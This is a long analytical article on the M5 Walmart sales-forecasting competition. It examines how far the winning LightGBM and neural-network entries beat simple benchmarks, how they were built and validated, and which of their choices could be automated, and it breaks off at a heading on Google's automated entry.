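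The 20% cutoff makes the five winners look more exceptional than they were. The gap between fifth and sixth place was 0.008, the same as between first and second. The order of the top five is also unreliable. Hewamalage and colleagues repeatedly split the product-store series into random halves and ranked the top five methods on each half by the official score. The correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.29.

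Kolassa, of the software company SAP, argues that the organisers paid too little attention to how well simple methods did. Since only 7.5% of teams beat ES_bu, Kolassa suggests, half seriously, that forecasters should start by assuming a 7.5% chance of beating it. Beating it takes more than assembling a machine-learning pipeline. Before spending heavily on data scientists, companies should compare their forecasts with a simple, much cheaper benchmark.

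The practical advice is sound, but 7.5% is too pessimistic a forecast for a serious project. Some teams may have lost interest, as Kolassa acknowledges. ES_bu was also the best of 24 benchmarks, and a company choosing an automatic method beforehand might have picked bottom-up ARIMA instead. About 36% of the teams beat seasonal naive. The proportion varies between contests. In the next M competition, which covered forecasting and investment decisions, 38 of 163 teams (23.3%) beat the simple forecasting benchmark, according to *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023).

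Kolassa's other evidence is the series-by-series comparison mentioned earlier, in which the winner beat ES_bu on only 58.5% of the series. ES_bu beat all five winning entries on 19.3%. These results make ES_bu a respectable competitor on individual products, but the 19.3% doesn't show that it was as good as the winners. Six equally good methods with independent errors would each come first on about 17% of the series, but the winning entries resembled one another, which makes it easier for a different kind of method to come first when they all miss in the same direction. The whole-number forecasts also left the runner-up with no real chance of coming first on most series.

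The organisers and Kolassa are both right about different things. A skilled team could reduce the M5 score a great deal, as the leading entries did, mainly by forecasting totals better. But the results of the other 5,000 or so teams show that a hand-built system doesn't necessarily beat a simple automatic one.

It is less clear that the winner's 22% advantage over ES_bu would hold up in other months. Ma and Fildes reran the winning method on five successive 28-day periods and compared it with several alternatives, including a separate regression for each product in each store. At the product-store level, the winning method's error was 9% to 10% lower than the regression's in every period, but over all levels its advantage ranged from 4% to 28%. Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery". They did not rerun ES_bu, so their results don't show the winner's margin over it in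 the other months.

Petropoulos and colleagues tested exponential smoothing over a longer period, using 13 successive 28-day windows and the 28,298 product-store series with more than two years of data. Its average RMSSE was 0.713, slightly better than the 0.717 of a simplified copy of the winning method. The copy left out the winner's recursive models, and its list of inputs doesn't include prices. Petropoulos and colleagues say that recursive models made no significant difference in preliminary tests. But Ma and Fildes found them more accurate at the product-store level in all five of their periods, typically by 1% to 3%, so leaving them out could easily account for the 0.6% gap. Exponential smoothing and the winning method are probably close in accuracy on individual products, and we can't tell from this test which is better.

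Kolassa suspects that Walmart was an unusually easy case for exponential smoothing. Walmart keeps its prices steadily low and runs few promotions, whereas many retailers run complicated promotions that cause sudden jumps in sales. A method that uses only past sales can't predict when the next promotion will come. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* provides some evidence against Kolassa's suspicion. It compares the characteristics of the M5 series with those of series from the grocery retailer Corporación Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain, and finds only minor differences. But promotions may not be equally easy to forecast even when sales histories look similar, so a retailer that relies on promotions should test ES_bu on its own promotion days.

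The value of a small gain in accuracy is also in dispute. Makridakis and colleagues say that small improvements can considerably reduce the stock a company needs to hold. Kolassa replies that the studies they cite don't apply to daily supermarket orders. One deals with a pharmaceutical company's monthly sales and another with spare parts for aircraft. Shops also often have to order in packs. If a shop has no stock and can order a product only in packs of eight, it will order one pack whether the forecast is four units or six. Kolassa examined 929 products at a European retailer and found that only 168 could be ordered singly and that the most common pack size was 12.

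## How the leading entries were built

After the contest, the organisers asked the 50 leading teams how they had made their forecasts, but obtained descriptions of only 17 methods, some from public posts on Kaggle. Makridakis and colleagues report that almost all of these resembled the winning entry, using LightGBM models each trained on the sales of one store, one department, or one department in one store. Wellens, Udenio and Boute write in *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting* that 45 of the top 50 teams trained LightGBM on groups of related series, but 17 descriptions are too few to establish that number. The five prize-winning methods are much better documented. The organisers checked that they could reproduce the forecasts, and three of the teams later published papers.

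### Choosing validation windows

The final month had no leaderboard, so each team needed its own way to choose a model. *Kaggle Time Series Competitions and Solutions (1)* (2020), a set of notes on the public discussions, lists several possible validation periods, including the last 28 days, the same 28 days in every year, and successive windows.

The four best teams all tested their models on successive 28-day windows at the end of the data. The winner and the runner-up used four windows, the fourth-placed team five, and the third-placed team 14. Four windows cover 1 February to 22 May 2016, so they include no days in June. Fourteen windows reach back to late April 2015, so they include the previous year's Memorial Day and the same weeks of June as the forecast period. But testing on more windows takes more computing, and the older ones may reflect shopping habits that have since changed.

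The fifth-placed team tested its models on 500 randomly chosen days. This breaks the usual rule that training data must come before the test period, because the days on either side of a test day stay in the training data. The team's high placing is a single result, so it is only weak evidence that testing this way is safe.

Many teams chose badly among their own forecasts. Only 415 beat ES_bu with the submission that counted, but 672 had made at least one that would have. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that misleading validation scores led teams to choose the wrong submission. Luck must also explain some of the difference, since the best of twenty submissions will often score well by chance.

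### Making the features

The feature table for LightGBM has a row for each product in each store on each day, or about 59 million rows. With 50 columns, it would hold about 3 billion numbers, or about 12 gigabytes at four bytes each. According to Packt's *Examining the 4th place solution’s ideas from Monsaraida*, low memory use was one reason high-ranking teams chose LightGBM.

Most of the winning teams used similar features: identifiers for the product and store, the calendar, special events, SNAP days, prices and past sales. The third-placed team had about 100 features. People have to decide how to express each kind of information. For example, Anderer and Li list several features for price alone, including the current price divided by the product's highest price, the number of different prices it has had, and the change since the previous week.

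If the model-aeroplane kit normally costs $15 and the store cuts the price to $12, the ratio of the current price to the highest price is 0.8. A tree can pick out discounts on kits, juice and board games with a single split that tests whether this ratio is below 0.85. A split on the price in dollars would mostly separate cheap products from expensive ones.

Product names are awkward as model inputs because there are 3,049 of them. Artefact (2021), a consultancy that wrote about its own M5 models, replaced each name with the product's average past sales. It calculated each average from earlier days only, so that no information about future sales leaked into the training data.

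The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, left past sales out of the inputs to the LightGBM models. Anderer and Li argue that prices, the time of year and special events can affect demand for slow-selling products more than recent sales do, and say that forecasts were more stable without sales features. The models could still learn that some products sell faster than others, because the product identifier was one of the inputs.

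### Dividing the data

Teams that used cross-learning had to decide how many series to train each model on. A large group provides more examples of rare events, but the products in a small group are more alike, so a pattern that holds for most of them is more likely to hold for any one of them.

All the winning LightGBM entries used groups that the organisers had defined. The runner-up and the fourth-placed team trained by store, and the fifth-placed team by department. The reasons were partly practical. Anderer and Li say that separate models for each store were simpler to train in parallel on Kaggle's computers. The winner trained models on three kinds of group and averaged them instead of picking one.

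### Choosing a loss function

The loss function is the measure of error that a model minimises during training. Several leading teams, including the first, third and fourth, used the Tweedie loss. For actual sales y and a forecast μ, it is:

L(y, μ) = −y × μ^(1−p) ÷ (1−p) + μ^(2−p) ÷ (2−p)

The formula comes from a family of probability distributions that suit shop sales well. Daily sales can be pictured as a random number of customers each buying a random amount, so they are exactly zero when no customer comes and occasionally large. The variance of sales is proportional to μ^p, where μ is expected sales and the user chooses p between 1 and 2, so sales of popular products fluctuate more.

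With p = 1.5, the loss simplifies to 2y/√μ + 2√μ. The kit sold four units in 14 days, so the total loss for a constant daily forecast is 8/√μ + 28√μ. That is 34.2 for a forecast of 0.1, 29.9 for the true average of 0.29, and 36 for a forecast of 1. As the forecast approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. The Tweedie loss is therefore lowest at the average, as the contest's squared errors are, and rules out the useless forecast of zero that absolute errors would reward.

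It differs from squared error in how it weights products. The slope of the loss, which tells the training procedure how strongly to correct a forecast, is:

dL/dμ = (μ − y) ÷ μ^p

For squared error the slope is 2(μ − y), where μ is the forecast and y is actual sales, so a one-unit error counts equally for every product. The Tweedie loss with p = 1.5 multiplies that slope by 8 if the forecast is 0.25 units a day, and by one eighth if the forecast is 4. The contest's RMSSE also gives less weight to errors on series that fluctuate a lot. Tweedie training is therefore somewhat closer to the contest's measure than squared error, although it does not account for the dollar weights or the totals.

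Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting with trees*, note that LightGBM offers a ready-made Tweedie loss, which the neural-network toolkits of the time did not. The fifth-placed team used the Poisson loss, μ − y ln μ, which corresponds to the Tweedie loss with p = 1. Some lower-ranked teams trained two models, one for the chance of any sale and one for the amount. For the kit, multiplying the 3/14 chance of a sale by the average of 4/3 units per selling day again gives 0.29.

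### Training and combining

During training, LightGBM automatically chooses how to split the data in each tree. People still have to set the number of trees or let the software set it through early stopping, which ends training once the error on held-back data stops falling. The fifth-placed team used early stopping, but the winner and the fourth-placed team did not.

Most teams built several models. They could keep the one with the lowest validation error, choose a model for each series, or average them all. Few of the leading teams looked for a single best model, and those that averaged usually weighted the models equally. For each series, the 16th-place team chose between LightGBM and a Kalman filter, a statistical method that revises its estimate after each observation.

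Averaging helps if the models make different errors. If six forecasts have errors of the same typical size s, and the correlation between any two of them is r, the typical error of their average is:

s × √((1 + 5r) ÷ 6)

If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them gives an error about 9% smaller than a single forecast's, but at a correlation of 0.99 it is only 0.4% smaller. Averaging can do little for slow-selling products, because every model misses the same chance variation in their sales. It can help more with the totals, where differences between the models matter more.

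### The winning entry

The winner, YeonJun In, was finishing an undergraduate degree. Makridakis and colleagues observe that the student had little knowledge of forecasting or experience building sales models, yet beat experienced Kaggle competitors. They suggest that such knowledge may become less important as machine learning spreads.

This conclusion needs some caution because Wellens and colleagues report that the winning entry adapted a widely read public notebook (a shared program that others can copy and run), which trained one recursive LightGBM model for each store. Entrants published about 650 scripts on Kaggle during the contest, so a newcomer could use features and settings that others had already worked out for the Walmart data. The win shows that an individual needs less expertise when other people have written good code to build on.

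The winner extended the notebook's approach to three kinds of group, each with a recursive and a direct version.

| Each model learns from | Recursive models | Direct models | Series in the kit's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 10 | 10 | 3,049 |
| One category in one store | 30 | 30 | 565 |
| One department in one store | 70 | 70 | 416 |
| All groups | 110 | 110 | |

That makes 220 models, but only six of them forecast any given series. The method takes the simple average of these six forecasts, as In and Jung (2022) explain in *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling*. The "partial pooling" in the title refers to the three groupings, because each model learns from many series but not all.

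In the direct version, a single model can cover all 28 days if it uses only sales figures from at least 28 days before the day being forecast, because those are already known for every day of the forecast. The textbook strategy instead trains a separate model for each future day, which would have required 3,080 models for the 110 groups.

According to Wellens and colleagues, the 220 models contain 660,000 trees, or 3,000 each on average. The winner used the same settings for 210 of the models and left most of those settings untuned, whereas an AutoML system typically uses much of its computation to search for good settings.

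The winner validated more carefully, looking at both the mean and the standard deviation of the errors over four windows. For example, a recursive model might score 0.48, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.60, and a direct one 0.56, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.59. The recursive model has the lower mean error, 0.55 against 0.57, but its standard deviation is about 0.06, almost four times as large. In the winner's actual tests, the recursive models were also more accurate on average but less stable, so the winner combined the two kinds.

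A program that ranked candidates only by average error would have kept the recursive models and dropped the rest. It could easily consider the spread too, but somebody would have to decide how much extra error to accept for more stability. Makridakis and colleagues mention no formula for this, so the winner presumably used judgement. Four windows also give only a rough estimate of the spread. In a contest with prizes for a few teams, an erratic model can even be the better choice, because a very good month wins money and there is no penalty for a very bad one. A shop that orders stock every week would prefer the steadier model.

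### One product in the winning system

Suppose the aeroplane kit belongs to the larger of the two hobby departments in a California store, and the 14 days of sales given earlier end on Sunday 22 May 2016, the last day of known data. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow the winning method.

In the table for Monday 23 May, the kit's row lists its identifiers, its price, the weekday, any special event and summaries of past sales. One summary might be average daily sales over the previous seven days. The kit sold one unit in that week, so the value for a recursive model is 1/7, or 0.14.

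Suppose the recursive store model forecasts 0.24 for Monday. To forecast Tuesday, the system treats that 0.24 as a real sale, so the seven-day average becomes (1 + 0.24)/7, or 0.18. By Thursday the week's one real sale has dropped out of the window. From the following Monday on, the average contains only the model's own forecasts. If those are too low, the average is too low as well, and the error can persist for the rest of the month.

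A direct model avoids this but uses older sales data. Its seven-day average for 23 May covers the week that ended on 25 April, and only the forecast for 19 June uses the week that ended on 22 May. If the kit's sales had doubled on 10 May, the direct models' sales features would not have reflected the increase until the forecasts for June.

For Saturday 28 May, the six forecasts might be:

| Model learns from | Recursive | Direct |
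|---|---|---|
| The store | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Hobbies in the store | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| The kit's department in the store | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The six forecasts sum to 1.80, so the system submits their average, 0.30. The winner did not adjust the totals afterwards, so the forecast of total sales was the sum of 30,490 such averages.

### How the other four entries differed

| Place | Models | Strategy | Loss | Adjustment |
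|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 LightGBM | Recursive and direct | Tweedie | None |
| 2 | 50 LightGBM, plus N-BEATS for total sales | No past sales in LightGBM | Asymmetric squared error | Multiplier in the loss function |
| 3 | 43 recurrent neural networks | Recursive | Tweedie | None |
| 4 | 40 LightGBM | Direct, by week | Tweedie | None |
| 5 | 7 LightGBM | Recursive | Poisson | Multipliers on finished forecasts |

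#### Second place: matching a separate forecast of the total

Anderer forecast the 24 series in the top five levels of the hierarchy with N-BEATS, a deep neural network that needs only past sales. For individual products, Anderer used LightGBM models, one for each store, and looked for product forecasts that added up to roughly the N-BEATS forecast of total sales. Anderer used the other 23 N-BEATS forecasts only as a check.

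The link between the two is a number λ, which Anderer and Li call the loss multiplier. They define the error as e = actual sales − forecast, and change the slope of the squared-error loss to:

−2e if the forecast is too high (e < 0)

−2λe if the forecast is too low or exactly right (e ≥ 0)

If λ is above 1, low forecasts count for more than high ones, and training pushes the forecasts up. If λ is below 1, training pushes them down. Anderer chose the λ that minimised:

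√((1/28) × Σ (T_t − S_t(λ))²), summed over the 28 forecast days

where T_t is the N-BEATS forecast of total sales on day t and S_t(λ) is the sum of the product forecasts. Actual sales do not appear in this formula, because they were still unknown. If N-BEATS had been 5% too high, this step would have pushed the product forecasts up to match it.

Makridakis and colleagues describe the multipliers as adjustments to the LightGBM forecasts, but Anderer and Li describe using them during training. Multiplying finished forecasts by 1.05 raises all of them by 5%, whereas the effect of λ depends on how much sales vary. For the kit, the best constant forecast under this loss is 4λ/(11 + 3λ), so λ = 1.1 raises it from 0.286 to 0.308, or almost 8%. For a product that sells 18 units one day and 22 the next, the same λ raises the forecast from 20 to 20.1, or 0.5%. The method therefore makes its largest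 percentage corrections on products with erratic sales, where bias is hardest to detect.

Anderer searched for λ by hand, trying values from a grid, then trained models with five values around the best one and averaged their forecasts. With ten stores, this gave 50 models. Anderer and Li say a business could easily automate the search. They aligned the forecasts only with total sales, partly because this took less computation and partly because of the weight the contest's score gave to the upper levels.

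Anderer also chose to stop training N-BEATS after ten rounds, because the network began to overfit after about 12. Anderer and Li later compared forecasts from ten and 12 rounds on the final month. With overestimates and underestimates cancelling out, the average error in total sales was 50 units a day with ten rounds and 306 with 12.

#### Third place: training on simulated sales

Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong used only neural networks. They started from DeepAR, which Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) developed at Amazon. DeepAR is a recurrent network, so it processes a series one day at a time and carries forward a summary of earlier days. It trains on many related series and produces a probability for each possible sales figure rather than a single forecast.

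In ordinary training, the network receives the previous day's actual sales at each step. When it forecasts a month ahead, those sales don't exist yet, so it has to use its own predictions. Jeon and Seong (2022), in *Robust recurrent network model for intermittent time-series forecasting*, removed this mismatch by training the network on values drawn at random from its own predicted distribution. If the network predicts a 75% chance that a product sells no units and a 20% chance that it sells one, the next step usually receives a 0 and sometimes a 1, regardless of actual sales. Training on these imperfect inputs reduces the harm that an occasional wrong value does to later forecasts.

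The final forecast was the plain average of the forecasts from 43 networks. These came from 12 training runs, because Jeon and Seong saved several versions of each network as it trained and kept those that did best over the 14 validation windows. They trained 24 of the 43 with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part.

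#### Fourth place: a model for each week

Masanori Miyahara trained four direct models for each store, one for each week of the forecast. The model for the first week can use sales from seven days before the forecast day, while the model for the fourth week can use only sales that are at least 28 days old. The early forecasts therefore draw on more recent data than a single direct model could use, and they avoid the errors that accumulate in a recursive model. This approach requires four times as many models. Miyahara did not tune the training settings.

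btrotta, in *Kaggle M5 competition*, went further and trained a separate model for each day. This entry used plain squared error and no adjustment factors, and it finished in about the top 4% with fewer than 300 lines of code.

#### Fifth place: matching the previous month

Alan Lahoud trained one recursive model for each of the seven departments, then corrected the results with a simple rule. For each department in each store, the average daily forecast had to equal average daily sales over the previous 28 days:

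multiplier = average sales in the last 28 days ÷ average forecast for the next 28 days

If a department sold 1,000 units a day and the model forecast an average of 950, the multiplier would be about 1.053. Every product forecast in that department would rise by 5.3%, so the kit's forecast would rise from 0.30 to 0.316. The ratios between weekdays and between products would stay the same.

The rule stops a recursive model from drifting up or down over the month, but it also cancels any real change in the model's forecasts. If toy sales always fall by 10% in June, the rule puts the forecast back at the May level. Lahoud was in effect assuming that last month's average predicted the overall level of sales better than the model did. That is reasonable for four weeks in May and June, but it would be a bad assumption for the four weeks after Christmas.

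### Judgement and mechanical search

| Step | People decided | Software computed |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Which days to test on, and how to weigh the mean against the spread | The error on those days |
| Features | Which columns to make | Which columns each tree uses |
| Dividing the data | Whether to train by store, category or department | – |
| Loss | Tweedie, Poisson or a custom formula | The trees or network weights that reduce the loss |
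| Training | When to stop N-BEATS (2nd); to train without early stopping (1st, 4th) | When to stop adding trees (5th); validation scores for saved networks (3rd) |
| Combining | Equal weights | The average |
| Adjusting | Whether to adjust, and what to match | The gap for each λ (2nd); the 28-day multipliers (5th) |

Januschowski and colleagues found that none of the top teams reported changing the code of LightGBM or similar packages. In their view, feature engineering, tuning settings and combining models decided the contest. Their point about tuning doesn't fit the winning entries very well, since the winner left most settings alone and Miyahara tuned none. These two teams mostly contributed choices about how to divide the data and the forecast period. They chose from a handful of options, and a program could have tried all of them if its designers had thought to include them.

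The published descriptions also understate how much judgement the teams used, because they mostly cover what the teams kept. For example, Anderer tried DeepAR for the individual products but found it hard to beat LightGBM with it. Jeon and Seong came third with a modified version of DeepAR.

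## Which hand-made choices improved accuracy

The M5 leaderboard compares whole systems, so it can't show which parts of a system helped. For example, the winner and the fourth-placed team used different product groups, numbers of models and forecasting strategies. Any of these differences could explain the gap between their scores, and some of the winner's choices may have made the forecasts worse. To isolate the effect of one choice, somebody has to run an ablation test, which means removing or replacing one part of a system, keeping the rest, and forecasting the same days again.

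The competition's organisers, Makridakis and colleagues, credit the leading teams' success to combining models, cross-learning, adjusting forecasts, careful validation and explanatory variables. Much of their evidence is that the top teams did these things, which is weak evidence unless the other teams did them less often. The organisers know little about how the other teams worked.

### Taking a forecasting system apart

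Bojer proposes ablation tests and supplies a framework for them, which divides a machine-learning forecasting system into 13 components in five areas:

- preprocessing: what to do about unusual values and missing ones;
- building the data set: the features, any transformation of the sales figures, and the choice and weighting of training examples;
- training and validation: the learning algorithm and its loss function, the strategy for forecasting several days ahead, the grouping of series, the evaluation of models, the tuning of settings, and the choice of which trained model makes the final forecast;
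- combining models;
- adjusting the finished forecasts.

Bojer used the framework to compare two leading entries in M5's companion contest, in which contestants forecast ranges of likely sales. The winner used LightGBM and left holiday months out of the training data. The third-placed team used a recurrent neural network and gave extra weight to the two most recent years. The two entries also differed in nearly every other component, so their ranks are very weak evidence about the effect of any one component. Bojer doubts that the learning algorithm was decisive, because many contestants used LightGBM or neural networks and got very different results.

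Researchers usually change one component at a time, because testing 13 components this way takes 13 reruns, while testing every combination takes 8,192, even with only two options per component. But a choice that helps one system can hurt another. The organisers ran two of their benchmarks both bottom-up and top-down. The bottom-up version's error was 7% lower than the top-down version's with exponential smoothing, but 14% higher with ARIMA.

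### Explanatory variables

Adding special events and SNAP days as explanatory variables cut the error of the top-down exponential smoothing benchmark by about 6% and that of the top-down ARIMA benchmark by 13%. The method and the test month stayed the same, so the extra information must account for the gain.

Almost all of that gain was in the totals. For exponential smoothing, the error fell by 25.5% for total sales and by 2.7% for departments within stores, but rose by 0.2% for single products in single stores. One reason is that a top-down method keeps each product's share of the total fixed. If the forecast for total sales rises by 5% on a SNAP day, so does the forecast for every product, including the model-aeroplane kit, which food benefits don't cover. A LightGBM model can learn to raise only the food forecasts, so this test may understate how much the information helped the leading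 teams.

These benchmarks did not use prices. The fourth-placed team and others reported that price features were important in their models, but this does not show how much accuracy the models would lose without them. A model may rely heavily on a feature and lose little accuracy when it is removed, because other features carry much of the same information.

Wellens, Boute and Udenio (2024), in *Simplifying tree-based methods for retail sales forecasting with explanatory variables*, come closer to testing this. They found that simple tree-based models could substantially outperform traditional methods on 4,523 products from a Belgian retailer. They then varied the models slightly and calculated Shapley values, which divide a forecast among its inputs, and concluded that the tree models' advantage depended on explanatory variables and extra feature engineering. Their findings also held on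 the M5 data. An automated pipeline that accepts only past sales probably loses much of this advantage, however well it tunes its models.

### Learning from many series

Essentially all of the top 50 teams used cross-learning. In *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting*, Zhao and Abolghasemi (2024) tested its effect on the M5 products directly. They changed only how many series each model learned from, and kept the algorithm (LightGBM), the inputs (61 days of past sales) and the range of settings the same. At the three most detailed levels, each product has 14 series: one for all stores combined, one for each of the three states and one for each of the ten stores.

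| Each model learns from | Number of models | Product in all stores | Product in one state | Product in one store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One series | 42,686 | 1.330 | 0.968 | 0.865 |
| The 14 series of one product | 3,049 | 1.160 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| All series | 1 | 0.773 | 0.806 | 0.907 |

The scores are mean absolute scaled errors, and lower is better. The single model's error was 42% lower than that of separate models on products' overall sales, but 5% higher on products in single stores. At that level, grouping by product worked best. Cross-learning therefore helped, but the best group size depended on the level. The results may not carry over fully to M5's own score, because absolute errors favour forecasts that are too low for slow-selling products and each model predicted only one day ahead.

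### A test over five months

Most leading entries combined cross-learning with bottom-up forecasting. Ma and Fildes tested this approach on their five 28-day periods, the last of which was the M5 test month. They trained LightGBM on all 30,490 product-store series together, using features from the winning entry, once with recursive and once with direct forecasting. They also ran the winner's published code, which trains on smaller groups of series.

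They compared these models with the separate regressions mentioned earlier and with a "middle-out" model, which used LightGBM to forecast the 70 department-in-store series and then divided each forecast among the products according to their recent shares of sales. Averaging the WRMSSE scores over the five periods gives:

| Method | Product-store level | All levels | Lowest and highest score, all levels |
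|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regressions | 0.928 | 0.696 | 0.592–0.852 |
| LightGBM on all series, recursive | 0.833 | 0.612 | 0.477–0.669 |
| LightGBM on all series, direct | 0.851 | 0.608 | 0.510–0.683 |
| By store, recursive | 0.837 | 0.618 | 0.474–0.686 |
| By store, direct | 0.856 | 0.664 | 0.525–0.773 |
| By category in store, recursive | 0.841 | 0.586 | 0.513–0.647 |
| By category in store, direct | 0.859 | 0.695 | 0.547–0.798 |
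| By department in store, recursive | 0.844 | 0.577 | 0.548–0.626 |
| By department in store, direct | 0.862 | 0.735 | 0.599–0.852 |
| The winner's average of the six grouped versions | 0.841 | 0.584 | 0.518–0.634 |
| Middle-out | 0.855 | 0.563 | 0.509–0.631 |

At the product-store level, the winning method and both LightGBM models trained on all series beat the regressions in every period. Ma and Fildes see this as a robust benefit of cross-learning. But the regressions also used a different algorithm and no past sales as inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cross-learning. Zhao and Abolghasemi's test isolates it better.

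How the data were grouped made little difference at the product-store level, where larger groups did about 1% better. Across all levels, the effect of grouping depended on the forecasting strategy. Moving from store groups to department groups cut the recursive models' error from 0.618 to 0.577 but raised the direct models' error from 0.664 to 0.735. The results therefore support small groups for recursive models, but training on all the data together for direct models.

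The results also varied a lot from month to month. The direct model trained on all series scored 0.510 in the test month, better than the winning entry, but 0.652 in the month before. The recursive version scored 0.660 in the test month and 0.477 in the month before. First and 50th place in M5 were 0.056 apart, so choosing between these two standard strategies could move a team hundreds of places up or down, depending on the month.

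The middle-out model did best on average, and it beat the winner's method in four of the five periods. Ma and Fildes then kept its forecasts for levels 1 to 9 and used the recursive model for individual products. They combined the two sets using optimal reconciliation, a formula that adjusts forecasts from different levels so that they add up. This lowered the average score slightly, to 0.556, and kept almost all of the recursive model's accuracy on individual products. Software can do all of this without human adjustment. However, Ma and Fildes say the approach depends on choosing a suitable middle level, and they report results for only one.

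### Averaging models

Some of the benefit of averaging is guaranteed by arithmetic. If e₁ to e_k are the errors of k forecasts and ‖e‖ is the root mean squared size of an error, then:

‖(e₁ + … + e_k) ÷ k‖ ≤ (‖e₁‖ + … + ‖e_k‖) ÷ k

The same holds for WRMSSE, which is a weighted sum of such terms. An average of several forecasts therefore can't score worse than the mean of their individual scores. It is harder for the average to beat the best forecast, or the one a team would have picked in advance.

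Ma and Fildes reran the winning code and scored its six versions separately. In the test month, the versions scored between 0.525 and 0.667 (lower is better), and the average of their forecasts scored 0.518, compared with the official score of 0.520. The best version, which consisted of the ten direct store models, would still have beaten the runner-up's 0.528. Adding the other 210 models improved the score by only about 1%.

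But the winner couldn't have known which ten models to keep. Over the four earlier periods the winner used for validation, the recursive department models had the lowest average error, at 0.584, compared with 0.600 for the average of all six versions. A program that kept the version with the best validation score would have picked the department models, scored 0.548 in the test month and finished around tenth. Using only the latest validation month, it would have picked the recursive store models, which scored 0.667 in the test month, barely better than ES_bu. Averaging meant the winner didn't have to pick, and it is easy to automate.

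The organisers' evidence on averaging is mixed. They say combinations of benchmarks outperformed the individual methods, but their scores show this mainly at the product-store level. Across all levels, three of the four combinations scored between their two components. For example, the average of ES_bu and bottom-up ARIMA did worse than ES_bu alone.

The organisers also averaged, with equal weights, the submissions of five teams that had done best at particular levels. These teams were officially ranked first, second, third, sixth and 28th. The average scored 0.510, 2% better than the winner, which shows that the leading entries made partly different errors. The organisers chose the five after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance would probably have gained less.

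Later studies avoid this problem. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, decided beforehand to average a tuned LightGBM model with a neural network that updates a summary of each product's state daily, using planned prices and events. On four M5 periods from November 2015 to February 2016, the average scored 0.658 (lower is better), against 0.697 for LightGBM and 0.709 for the network. Over the next 84 days, it scored 0.587, only about 1% better than the network's 0.595. *The cost of ensembling* compares eight combinations of up to ten models on M5 and another retail data set, and finds that two or three models often come close to the best result.

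### Tuning the settings

Iyer and Dabbeeru also automated the search for good LightGBM settings. Their program changed one setting at a time and retested promising changes with two more random seeds. It kept a change only if the average gain was larger than the normal variation between runs. In 51 runs on M5, it kept only one change, which cut the maximum number of leaves per tree to a quarter. This reduced the error from 0.603 to 0.556 on the periods used for the search, and from 0.553 to 0.522 on a later period that the program had not used. The program also tried other loss functions, learning rates and windows of past sales, but none produced a large enough further gain.

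That is a good result for a mechanical search, but the same procedure did less well elsewhere. Across nine retail data sets, the gain from a LightGBM change during the search had a correlation of only 0.05 with its gain on the later period. On five of the nine, the final settings did worse on the later period than the original ones. Testing on one later period per data set is noisy, but these results suggest that the winner was sensible to leave most settings untuned.

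### Trees as black boxes

Januschowski and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, argue that tree models did well in M5 because teams could use them without understanding or changing their inner workings. LightGBM handles missing values itself. Multiplying a column of inputs by 1,000 makes no difference to its trees, because they only use whether each value is above or below a threshold, but it can ruin a neural network's training. LightGBM's default settings are also good. One team came 59th with LightGBM and very little feature engineering.

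They argue that neural networks still needed skilled adjustment. As an example, they ran DeepAR, the network that the third-placed team had modified, on the product-store series and measured the error in its forecasts of the whole range of possible sales. DeepAR scored 0.440 with its default settings. Replacing the default probability distribution with the negative binomial, which suits counts of items sold, cut the error by 21%, to 0.347. The winner of the companion contest scored 0.336.

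This comparison shows how much one setting can matter, but it doesn't quite establish the general claim. In the same test, another network, MQCNN, scored 0.351 with its default settings. Tree models don't always do well without help either, since the organisers' random forests finished behind a moving average. The DeepAR result is encouraging for automated pipelines, because a program that doesn't know sales are counts, as an expert does, could still find the better distribution by trying both.

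### What software can copy

| Choice | Evidence that it helped in M5 | Can software make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event and SNAP features | Measured: 6% and 13% lower error in two benchmarks | Yes, if somebody supplies the data |
| Price features | Mostly inferred from leading entries | Yes, from a standard list of ratios and changes |
| Features from past sales | Mostly inferred; the runner-up's LightGBM models did without them | Yes |
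| Tweedie loss | Mostly inferred | Yes, by trying the available losses |
| Cross-learning | Measured: large gains at some levels | Yes |
| Choice of groups | Measured: the effect changes with the forecasting strategy | Yes, but the search needs many test periods |
| Averaging | Measured: small gain over the best model, large protection against a bad pick | Yes |
| Rolling validation | Inferred from leading entries | Yes |
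| Trading average error against stability | Inferred from the winning entry | Only after a person sets the trade-off |
| Adjusting forecasts to match a total or last month's sales | Inferred from second and fifth place | The arithmetic, yes; deciding when to trust the target is harder |

Most of the choices with measured benefits are easy to automate, while those that depended most on judgement about this data set have the weakest evidence. Makridakis and colleagues call the adjustments beneficial, but they did not compare the same entries with and without them. Ma and Fildes found that the runner-up's separate N-BEATS forecast of total sales scored 0.344 in the test month, worse than the 0.188 they got by adding up the forecasts of their direct LightGBM model. It is therefore hard to credit the runner-up's adjustment with any general benefit.

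"Yes" in the last column means a program could make the choice, whether or not existing products do. But a designer who has read about M5 knows which options to include, so copying the winners' choices in 2026 is much easier than finding them was in 2020.

### Did the winners know more about retail?

The evidence doesn't strongly support the idea that the best teams did well because they understood shops. The winner was a newcomer who built on a public notebook. Januschowski and colleagues describe the leading teams' features as mostly standard, and note that most successful teams brought in no outside data. Makridakis and colleagues go further and say that the successful approaches relied mainly on experiment and didn't require understanding the data.

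Comparing a product's price with its highest past price is useful because shoppers respond to discounts, and whoever first built that feature presumably knew this. Januschowski and colleagues quote a contestant who thought stockouts were a more urgent problem than making forecasts agree across the levels of the hierarchy. The M5 data don't record stockouts, so a run of zero sales could mean that nobody wanted the product or that the store had none to sell. The third-placed team gave its neural networks information about these runs.

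This is fairly basic knowledge that any competent designer could build into a retail forecasting product. The organisers also gave much of it to every team by marking holidays and SNAP days in the data. The leading teams probably owed more to good experiments, other people's shared code and some luck in how well their models suited the test month than to any special understanding of Walmart. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving equally skilled modellers the same data and telling only half of them how the stores operate.

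## How Google's automated entry worked and where it placed

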